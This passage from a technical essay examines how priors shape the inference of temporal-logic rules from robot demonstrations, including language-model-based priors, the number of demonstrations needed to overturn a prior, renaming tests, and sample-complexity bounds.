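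A hundred copies of f2 would raise the odds to about 770,000 to 1, because α has less weight as the samples accumulate. Increasing α to 10 would bring the odds back to 9,400 to 1. The grammar therefore protects a rule that the model never writes, but how well it does so depends on α, which designers may leave at its default.

The fitted grammar in effect also acts as the prior, because the search stops at the first program that fits the examples. Barke and colleagues build the grammar from samples that depend on the task's examples, so the examples shape the weights before they rule out any programs. They warn that a guided search can be slower than an unguided one if the samples contain many irrelevant operators.

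### Scoring formulas by the model's own probability

A language model can also score a formula found by another method, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the formula's successive symbols. Used as a prior, this score excludes no formula in principle, because a standard model gives every string some probability. Nobody appears to have tested this prior on temporal logic. The nearest evidence is Ellis's study of the number game, which keeps the proposal and the prior separate.

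In that study, the model Codex receives example numbers such as 16, 8, 2 and 64 and proposes descriptions in English. A small open model, CodeGen 350M, then scores each description as text. Codex also translates each description into Python code that determines which numbers belong to the concept. The likelihood follows the size principle, with a small allowance for exceptions.

With 50 to 100 proposals, this prior fitted the average ratings of eight participants fairly well. A prior that Ellis tuned to human judgements fitted much better. Proposals made without the example numbers fitted poorly, because there are too many possible concepts to guess the right one blindly. GPT-4's direct answers about whether a number belonged to the concept were also quite unlike people's.

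Replacing English with Python made the fit significantly worse, even with a tuned prior. LTL could have the same problem, since a formula's probability as a string of symbols may be only weakly related to how plausible the rule is. Scoring an English description of each formula might work better, but it would bring back the translation errors discussed earlier. The score would also depend on wording. "No collisions" and "the robot never touches anything it shouldn't" could mean the same rule in a given task, but the longer phrase will usually be less probable.

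### What the proposition names contribute

A language model can propose a safety rule based on the name "collision". If the same column of truth values is named "p7", the model can use only the fact that p7 never occurs in the demonstrations. Suppose this renaming changes the counts of the 100 samples in the example from 10, 20 and 70 to 50, 40 and 10. The probability of f4 then falls from 95% to 51% without importance weights, but is 52% under either name with them.

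So the correction also removes the common sense that made the language model attractive. For the word "collision" to count as evidence for f4, it has to affect p. A designer could raise the weight of the safety clause by hand or use the model's probability as the prior.

No published experiment seems to rename or hide propositions while a language model infers a temporal rule from traces. The closest one, by Andresel and colleagues, tests translation from English into LTL. They used six sentences with the same structure, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every message is eventually delivered". On its own, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly translated three as G(p → F q). It translated the other three as G F q. If q is the delivery of a message, this formula requires only that a finite trace end with a delivery, whether or not anyone sent a message. With retrieved examples,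 constrained output and parser feedback, the model translated all six correctly. Adding the LTL grammar to the prompt reduced that to four.

Those sentences all use ordinary words, so they don't show what happens with names like "p7". *INDUCTION* (2026) includes a small pilot on rules in first-order logic that replaced abstract names such as P and Q with nonsense names such as Foo and Bar. Out of 30 tasks, Gemini 3 went from 12 correct answers to 10, and GPT-5.2 from 20 to 22. Differences this small could easily be chance. The pilot also shows that recent models can infer some rules without meaningful names, unlike GPT-4 in the Janaka tests.

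Other researchers treat any effect of names as a fault. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, cite a study in which language models' performance on coding tasks fell by up to 70% after changes that preserved the program's meaning, including renamed variables. Their own network is guaranteed to give the same output, apart from the names, when someone renames the propositions. Their LTL task is to produce a trace that satisfies a given formula, where names are irrelevant. For inferring household rules, the same guarantee would prevent the network from learning anything from the word "collision".

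Their measure of consistency would still be useful. Give the model n renamed versions of a problem, change the names back in its answers, and count the distinct answers, u. Alpha-covariance is then

$$1 - \frac{u - 1}{n - 1}$$

The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. It depends on the number of distinct answers, not on how often each occurs. The unaided model translated the six sentences above into two forms, which would score 0.8 although half the translations were wrong.

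A proper test for specification inference could work like this:

1. Generate acceptable traces from known rules. Some rules should match common sense, such as avoiding collisions, and others should contradict it, such as a crash-test robot that must hit a barrier.
2. Present the same traces with four sets of names: ordinary words, synonyms, neutral codes such as p7, and ordinary words swapped between propositions.
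3. Keep the prompt, model version and sampling settings fixed, and draw perhaps 200 formulas for each set.
4. Change the names back, then count how often the true rule appears and how often the model adds a safety clause.

Comparing results for ordinary words and neutral codes would measure how much the names contribute, and comparing synonyms would show how much depends on wording alone. Swapping names would show how readily the model relies on a familiar word over the traces. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) uses a similar swap for translation, giving each symbol the name of another with a completely different meaning. Shuffling the neutral codes should have no effect, which could be checked with alpha-covariance.

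The risk is greater if the model also chooses the propositions. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models often merged several conditions into one proposition, or created "connection unsuccessful" instead of negating "connection successful". A learner that treats those two propositions as independent could return a rule that requires both to be true at once. Merging "collision" and "plate in place" into one proposition would make it impossible to express a ban on all collisions.

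### Common sense and its costs

Language models clearly help when someone explains the task or when a search needs an order in which to try operators. For temporal logic, it is still an open question whether their common sense improves inference from unexplained demonstrations, and their drawbacks are easier to document than this benefit.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. When Andresel and colleagues added a description of LTL's grammar to the prompt, without constraining the output, accuracy fell for all four models they tested, from 68.5% to 34.2% for the largest. If a designer used the outputs as a prior, this apparently helpful edit would change the prior, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

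Changing the model has similar effects. Andresel and colleagues also list published results for nl2spec, an earlier translation system, which scored 44.4% on the 36 harder sentences with OpenAI's Codex and 33.3% with the later GPT-3.5. A robot that learned its rules through such a system could infer a different rule from the same demonstrations after a model update.

The hardest drawback to measure is that the model's support, the set of formulas it could propose, is unknown. A designer can work out which formulas a set of templates excludes, but a language model comes with no list of what it excludes. If a formula never appears in 200 independent draws, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model writes it less than about 1.5% of the time. Language models also don't reliably favour short formulas. In *INDUCTION*, GPT-5.2 and the later GPT-5.4 solved some tasks only with formulas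 much larger than the intended rule.

A designer can reduce these risks by combining the model's proposals with every formula from a set of templates, removing duplicates, and scoring the combined list with a written prior and likelihood. For the table, the 21 template formulas used earlier would add almost no computing time. Saving the list would also let others recompute the posterior after the language model changes.

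## How strongly does the prior decide which rule is inferred?

Suppose two learners see the same demonstrations and use the same likelihood, but start with different priors. Bayes' rule determines how long they will disagree. For two formulas φ and ψ, dividing one posterior by the other cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{P(\varphi \mid D)}{P(\psi \mid D)} = \frac{P(\varphi)}{P(\psi)} \times \frac{P(D \mid \varphi)}{P(D \mid \psi)}$$

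If there are n independent demonstrations, and each is r times as probable under φ as under ψ, the last fraction is rⁿ:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times r^n$$

If the prior odds are K to 1 against φ, then φ becomes the more probable rule once rⁿ > K, or n > log K / log r. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of K. With r = 2, raising the prior odds against φ by a factor of a thousand adds about ten demonstrations.

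### Plate before bowl, or either order?

Formula f2 requires both pieces in any order, and f3 also requires the plate before the bowl. In Shah and colleagues' model, f3 has both of f2's clauses plus ¬b U a, so each plate-first demonstration multiplies the odds of f3 over f2 by 2. If the likelihood is based instead on how many three-step traces each formula accepts, the factor is 392/280, or 1.4. The table shows how many plate-first demonstrations it takes for f3 to become more probable than f2 under priors from the earlier sections.

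| Prior | Prior odds, f3 to f2 | Demonstrations needed, r = 2 | Demonstrations needed, r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | f2 excluded | 0 | 0 |
| Sets of chains | 0.35 to 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to the power of minus size | 1 to 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Forests, as printed | 1 to 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Worked grammar | 1 to 75 | 7 | 13 |
| Eleven-symbol code | 1 to 121 | 7 | 15 |
| Grammar fitted to ten copies of f2 | 1 to 9,400 | 14 | 28 |

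A stricter standard than f3 overtaking f2 is that f3 be 19 times as probable. With r = 2, this takes 5 demonstrations under the sets-of-chains prior, 8 under the forest prior and 11 under the worked grammar. With the plain likelihood, r is 1, so demonstrations never change the odds. Under the worked grammar, f2 would still be 75 times as probable as f3 after a thousand plate-first demonstrations.

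A strong prior against f3 is useful if f2 is the true rule. Suppose people set down eight pieces, which form 28 pairs, in random order. The chance that a given pair keeps the same order in all n demonstrations is 2¹⁻ⁿ, so after four demonstrations an average of 3.5 pairs will have kept the same order by chance. The printed forest prior makes each extra ordered pair ten times less probable, but four consistent demonstrations multiply the odds of that pair by 16, so the learner will probably adopt a rule that doesn't exist. With prior odds of 75 to 1 against each extra pair, the evidence would not outweigh the prior until the seventh demonstration, when an average of only 0.44 pairs would have kept the same order by chance.

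Demonstrators' habits are harder to guard against than coincidental patterns. In Shah and colleagues' table-setting data, demonstrators placed the fork before the spoon in 67 of 71 demonstrations. A random sample of seven of those demonstrations would contain no exception about 65% of the time, so this habit would usually be inferred as a rule even under the more sceptical prior.

### Priors that disagree about "no collision"

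The priors with both f2 and f3 in their support differ mostly in how much data it takes before f3 becomes more probable than f2. They also differ in whether f4, which adds "no collision" to f3, starts out more probable than f3. Shah and colleagues include each possible constraint with probability 0.8, which favours f4 by 4 to 1. A size prior favours f3 because f4 has four more symbols.

| Prior | Prior odds, f4 to f3 | Demonstrations needed, r = 2 | Demonstrations needed, r = 8 |
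|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion with probability 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to the power of minus size | 1 to 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Worked grammar | 1 to 5,000 | 13 | 5 |
| Eleven-symbol code | 1 to 14,641 | 14 | 5 |

With r = 2 and three demonstrations without a collision, a robot with the inclusion prior would favour f4 by 32 to 1. A robot with the prior 2^(-size) would still favour f3 by 2 to 1, and if it acted on its best guess, it would treat knocking over a glass as acceptable.

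Both priors are defensible. If a designer has listed a constraint as possible, it probably applies to the task. But most statements that someone could write about a task are not rules, and a size penalty reflects this.

The factor of 8 assumes that a collision has a 50% chance of happening at each of three steps. If collisions happen by chance at only 1% of steps, as in the earlier information-gain example, three clean steps are only about 3% more probable under f4 than under f3. f4 would then need 92 demonstrations to take the lead under the size prior and 283 under the worked grammar. A designer's prior therefore matters most for safety rules about rare events, because the demonstrations contain so little evidence about them.

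### Demonstrations that overturn the prior

As demonstrations accumulate, there are three possible cases. The data may overturn the prior's initial preference, the data may never distinguish the true rule from a rival, or the prior may assign the true rule zero probability.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show how quickly data can overturn a prior if the likelihood takes the map into account. In their version of the earlier recharging task, which has a limit of ten steps, the teacher gives six demonstrations. One fails because the agent keeps slipping sideways and runs out of time to dry off. The learner doesn't know which one failed.

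| Rule | Log likelihood, relative to "true" |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

These are natural logarithms, so the full task leads its closest rival by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000. A prior could reverse this only by making the lava clause more than 160,000 times less probable. Under the eleven-symbol code, four extra symbols make a formula about 14,600 times less probable, so the data would easily outweigh this prior.

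The table also shows that one factor per clause is a crude approximation, because the evidence for a clause depends on the rest of the formula. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the log likelihood by 1, but adding it to "recharge, but not while wet" raises it by 12.

Six demonstrations would not outweigh every prior. Under the description-length code from earlier, the full task, written as a single automaton, has a description length about 59 greater than that of the rule that accepts everything. Six demonstrations favor the full task by 27 in log-likelihood, so at the same rate the learner would need about 13 demonstrations to close the gap. Writing the task as three joined automata reduces the difference in length to 28.5, and seven demonstrations would be enough. This comparison is rough because the code and the likelihoods come from different papers on similar grids.

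Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia mostly leave the prior aside, but say a good one is essential to avoid overfitting or to learn from only one or two demonstrations. They also warn that a prior can make the search arbitrarily harder, since it can outweigh the structure that makes their likelihood convenient to optimise.

### Formulas that the data never separate

If r is exactly 1, demonstrations never change the prior odds. This can happen because the likelihood is plain, or because two formulas permit the same behaviour where the demonstrations take place. Suppose the bowls are stacked under the plates, so nobody can reach a bowl before taking a plate. Every possible demonstration then satisfies ¬b U a once the bowl arrives, so f2 and f3 accept the same feasible executions. The choice between them has no effect in that kitchen, but it could matter in one where the bowls have their own shelf.

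The examples may also happen to omit the cases that would separate two formulas. Roy and colleagues' tests of PriTL include one task of this kind and one where more data solved the problem:

- **The task "a, then b".** With 10 examples, PriTL returned only "eventually b", with a probability bound. With larger samples it returned "eventually a" and "eventually b", but never the order.
- **The task "always eventually a, and eventually b".** With up to 40 examples, PriTL returned only "eventually b". With 50 and 60, it returned both requirements.

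The formula inferred for the first task leaves out the order, which suggests that no example showed both things done in the wrong order. If so, PriTL's preference for small formulas would keep the order out of the formula however many similar examples it received.

When the demonstrator is itself an optimised system, its behaviour may not reveal which formula it was trained on. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which examines agents trained with rewards based on temporal logic, proves that two formulas can share perfect optimal policies when every trace that satisfies one also satisfies the other. A difference between agents trained on the two formulas may then come only from tie-breaking during training.

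In the table example, a robot trained on f2 might put the plate first in every run. The clause-count likelihood would double the odds of f3 each time. But if the robot chose an order once, at random, and kept to it, a thousand runs reflect a single choice, so together they are only twice as probable under f3 as under f2. Under the worked grammar, the correct odds would stay at 37.5 to 1 in favour of f2, while the clause-count learner would switch to f3 after seven runs. People with fixed habits cause a milder version of the same error.

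More demonstrations of the same kind cannot resolve these cases. The designer has to either change the conditions, for instance by giving the bowls their own shelf, or ask the teacher about an execution that satisfies one formula but violates another.

### True rules outside the support

If the true rule has prior probability zero, more data can make the learner more confident in a wrong one. Suppose the true rule is f2 and the designer uses the one-chain prior, which allows only "plate first" and "bowl first". Ten people set the table, six of them starting with the plate and four with the bowl. Take Shah and colleagues' likelihood with the penalty read on the log scale. A demonstration that satisfies one of the three-clause formulas multiplies its score by 2³, and one that violates it multiplies its score by 2⁻¹². The odds of "plate first" against "bowl first" are then

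$$\left(\frac{2^{3}}{2^{-12}}\right)^{6-4} = 2^{30}$$

or about a billion to one, for a rule that four of the ten demonstrations break. The likelihood of f2 is 2⁵⁰ times that of "plate first", but this has no effect because f2 isn't in the comparison. The posterior only divides probability among the formulas in the support, so it can be almost certain of the least bad one.

A stricter likelihood would have exposed the problem. If a violation gave a formula a likelihood of zero, both formulas would be at zero once the learner had seen both orders, and the posterior would be undefined. Tolerance for mistakes is necessary with real people, but it removes this warning. A simple substitute is to count the demonstrations that violate the MAP formula, and four in ten is too many to dismiss as mistakes.

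Leaving formulas out of the prior can also help. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave equal prior weight to 930 specifications from a small grammar, so their prior affected the result almost entirely through which specifications it included. They prove that, among nested specifications satisfied by the same demonstrations, the most restrictive one has the highest posterior. If the prior included every possible specification, the most restrictive one would just list the demonstrations, as f5 does. With only the 930, five demonstrations were enough to recover the exact rule about drying off before recharging, which the robot then added to the requirements it already had.

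### How many labelled examples are enough?

Posterior odds compare formulas with each other, but they don't guarantee that the winner is close to the truth. For labelled examples drawn independently at random, the Occam bound does. Let ε be the error rate that the designer will tolerate, δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it, and P the prior probability of the formula that the learner returns. If that formula classifies all m examples correctly, the guarantee holds when

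$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The derivation takes three steps:

1. A formula with an error rate above ε classifies one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It classifies all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The designer divides the total risk δ among the formulas in proportion to their prior probabilities, so each formula gets a share of Pδ.
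3. A bad formula stays within its share if e^(−εm) is at most Pδ, and solving for m gives the bound. The prior probabilities add up to at most one, so the shares add up to at most δ.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use this bound for programs and trace it to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. The bound holds even if the prior is badly wrong, provided the designer fixes the prior before seeing the examples. The prior's values must also sum to at most one, which rules out the 2^(−size) prior for the eleven-symbol language.

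With δ at 0.05 and ε at 0.1, the bound gives these numbers for two priors:

| Formula | Worked grammar: P | Examples | Sets of chains: P | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f3 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 175 | 0.045 | about 61 |
| f4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 260 | 0.18 | 48 |

The sets-of-chains probability for f3 is the product of 0.8 × 0.8 for the two goals, 0.2 for leaving out "no collision" and 0.35 for the order. Adding "no collision" raises the number of examples required by 85 under the grammar but lowers it by 13 under the sets-of-chains prior, under which constraints are likely to apply. These numbers are sufficient, but a learner could well find the right rule with fewer examples.

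The error rate is measured on traces from the source that produced the examples. If all three-step traces are equally likely, f2 and f3 disagree on 22% of them, so a tolerance of 10% is enough to tell them apart. If the examples come from a household where only 5% of traces have the bowl first, confusing the two formulas adds an error of at most 5%, so the learner could return either one and stay within the bound.

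The bound doesn't hold when all the demonstrations are acceptable, because its first step assumes that every bad formula has some chance of contradicting a demonstration. The formula "true" fits every acceptable demonstration, even though it misclassifies 477 of the 512 three-step traces if f4 is the real rule. If the demonstrations are independent draws from acceptable behaviour, the same argument still limits how often the inferred formula rejects an acceptable execution. It doesn't limit how many unacceptable executions the formula accepts, which is usually the more dangerous mistake. Repeated demonstrations by a handful of people are not independent, so even this weaker guarantee doesn't cover them.

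Asking well-chosen questions can reduce the number of labels. In Chan and Cotterell's method, the learner chooses an input, asks for the correct output, and stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half the posterior probability. If every answer carries at least γ bits of information and the true program starts with no more than half the probability, the number of questions is at most

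$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma} \log_2 \frac{1}{2P} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The same formula applies if the learner shows traces and asks whether each is acceptable. A yes/no answer is guaranteed to provide one bit of information only if the learner currently considers both answers equally likely. If this holds for every question, f3 needs at most 20 questions under the worked grammar and 4 under the sets-of-chains prior. If the more likely answer has a probability of about 71% each time, each answer is guaranteed to provide only half a bit, and the maximums rise to 40 and 7 questions.

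The prior still affects which rule is inferred, as well as the number of questions. Chan and Cotterell prove that the method returns a wrong group exactly when some group fits every answer and has more prior probability than the true one. The learner can therefore stop early with a wrong rule because the prior favoured it.

### Studies that change only the prior

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only the prior over temporal logic formulas while keeping the demonstrations, likelihood and search the same. The closest is still Shah and colleagues' 2018 comparison of the sets-of-chains and forest priors, which has the problems described earlier. Work on related kinds of rules gives some idea of what such a study might find.

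The cleanest experiment concerns spatial rules. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, asked people to show how to arrange objects in a box, and inferred rules such as "green objects are east of red ones". Their method finds the clauses that hold in every demonstration, then keeps those that random placement would be unlikely to satisfy. They ran it on the same demonstrations with three templates:

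| Template | Clauses checked, on average | Average time | Overlap with the original rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49,000 | 4.5 seconds | 1 |
| Relaxed | 470,000 | 61 seconds | 1 |
| Restrictive | 30,000 | 2.6 seconds | 0.76 |

The relaxed template enlarged the prior's support to almost ten times as many clauses. Inference took longer but produced the same rules for every participant. The restrictive template shrank the support by excluding one family of north–south relations, which changed about a quarter of the result and removed rules that the demonstrations supported.

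Cuellar and colleagues conclude that their original template imposed little bias. That seems fair for the extra clauses they tried, but the method's design may partly explain the result. The method skips any clause that follows from one it has already accepted, and it has no prior weights that extra clauses would dilute. Adding clauses might have a larger effect on a Bayesian learner that divides probability among all the candidates.

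Chan and Cotterell applied the previous section's importance weights to programs that a language model wrote. This method needed significantly fewer examples than a control that gave the same weight to every program that fitted the examples. They tested both on 1,114 Python functions, with the names removed so the models couldn't guess a function's purpose from them.

When a separate check determines whether an answer is correct, the prior mostly affects how long the search takes. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, search for programs that satisfy a logical specification. Their tool solved 30 of 32 problems with a language model guiding the search, while the best version without one solved 22. The model alone solved none. The guided and unguided versions may differ in other ways, so the gain may not be due to the prior alone. All 30 programs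 came with proofs of correctness, so the prior could not cause a wrong program to be accepted. Specification inference from demonstrations has no such check, because the specification is what has to be inferred.

In the earlier results, new grammar weights clearly helped Barke and colleagues' program search but barely changed how many equations Brence and colleagues recovered.

*Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) compares three priors over programs built from the same operators. One is a probabilistic grammar with fixed, equal weights, and the other two are adaptor grammars, which make pieces of earlier programs more probable in later ones. The paper models how people learn sequences, so a good match to human learning wouldn't show that a prior recovers true rules. Researchers could adapt the design to temporal logic by giving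 learners with different priors the same demonstrations and counting how often each finds the rule that produced them.

### Checking how much a result depends on its prior

The simplest way to check a prior is to draw perhaps 50 rules from it and read them, which requires no demonstrations. With the worked grammar, about 20 of the 50 would be single propositions such as "a", which constrain only the first step and are hardly ever household rules. The clause G ¬c, alone or joined to others with "and", would appear in about one draw in 400, compared with four in five when the designer includes it with probability 0.8. Sampling can also catch mistakes in the program. Anyone who read a few draws from the printed forest and sets-of-chains priors would have questioned the claim that forests favour longer chains.

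Another check is to rerun the inference with a second prior that a reasonable designer might have chosen instead. For example, one prior might expect constraints to apply, while the other penalises every symbol. Changing an inclusion probability from 0.8 to 0.75 tests very little. If the learner has saved its sampled formulas, a full rerun may be unnecessary, because multiplying each formula's weight by the ratio of its new prior probability to its old one gives the new posterior. This shortcut fails for formulas that the first search never visited, including any that the first prior excluded.

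Reporting prior odds beside posterior odds then lets readers see what the demonstrations contributed. Here are the odds of f3 to f2 after four plate-first demonstrations, with r = 2:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of f3, if these are the only candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of chains | 1.2 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 2 to the power of minus size | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Forests, as printed | 1 to 10 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
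| Worked grammar | 1 to 75 | 1 to 4.7 | 18% |

Reporting only the 95% probability from the sets-of-chains prior would hide how fragile that result is. The factor of 16 from the demonstrations is more useful because readers can combine it with their own priors. A reader would now favour f3 only if their prior odds against it were below 16 to 1. Comparing the probabilities before and after the demonstrations also works for single clauses. If "no collision" has a probability of 80% both times, the learner has found no evidence for it, even though 80% is high.

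Designers can also test whether the prior's probabilities are reliable across many tasks with known rules. Rules given a probability of about 70% should be correct about 70% of the time. Chan and Cotterell ran a similar test on six language models. For every model, the group of programs with the most prior probability was correct far less often than that probability suggested.

The test rules have to come from somewhere other than the learner's own prior, because exact inference always looks well calibrated on rules drawn from that prior. Rules written by people who haven't seen the templates or the grammar make a harder test and also show how often the true rule is outside the prior's support.
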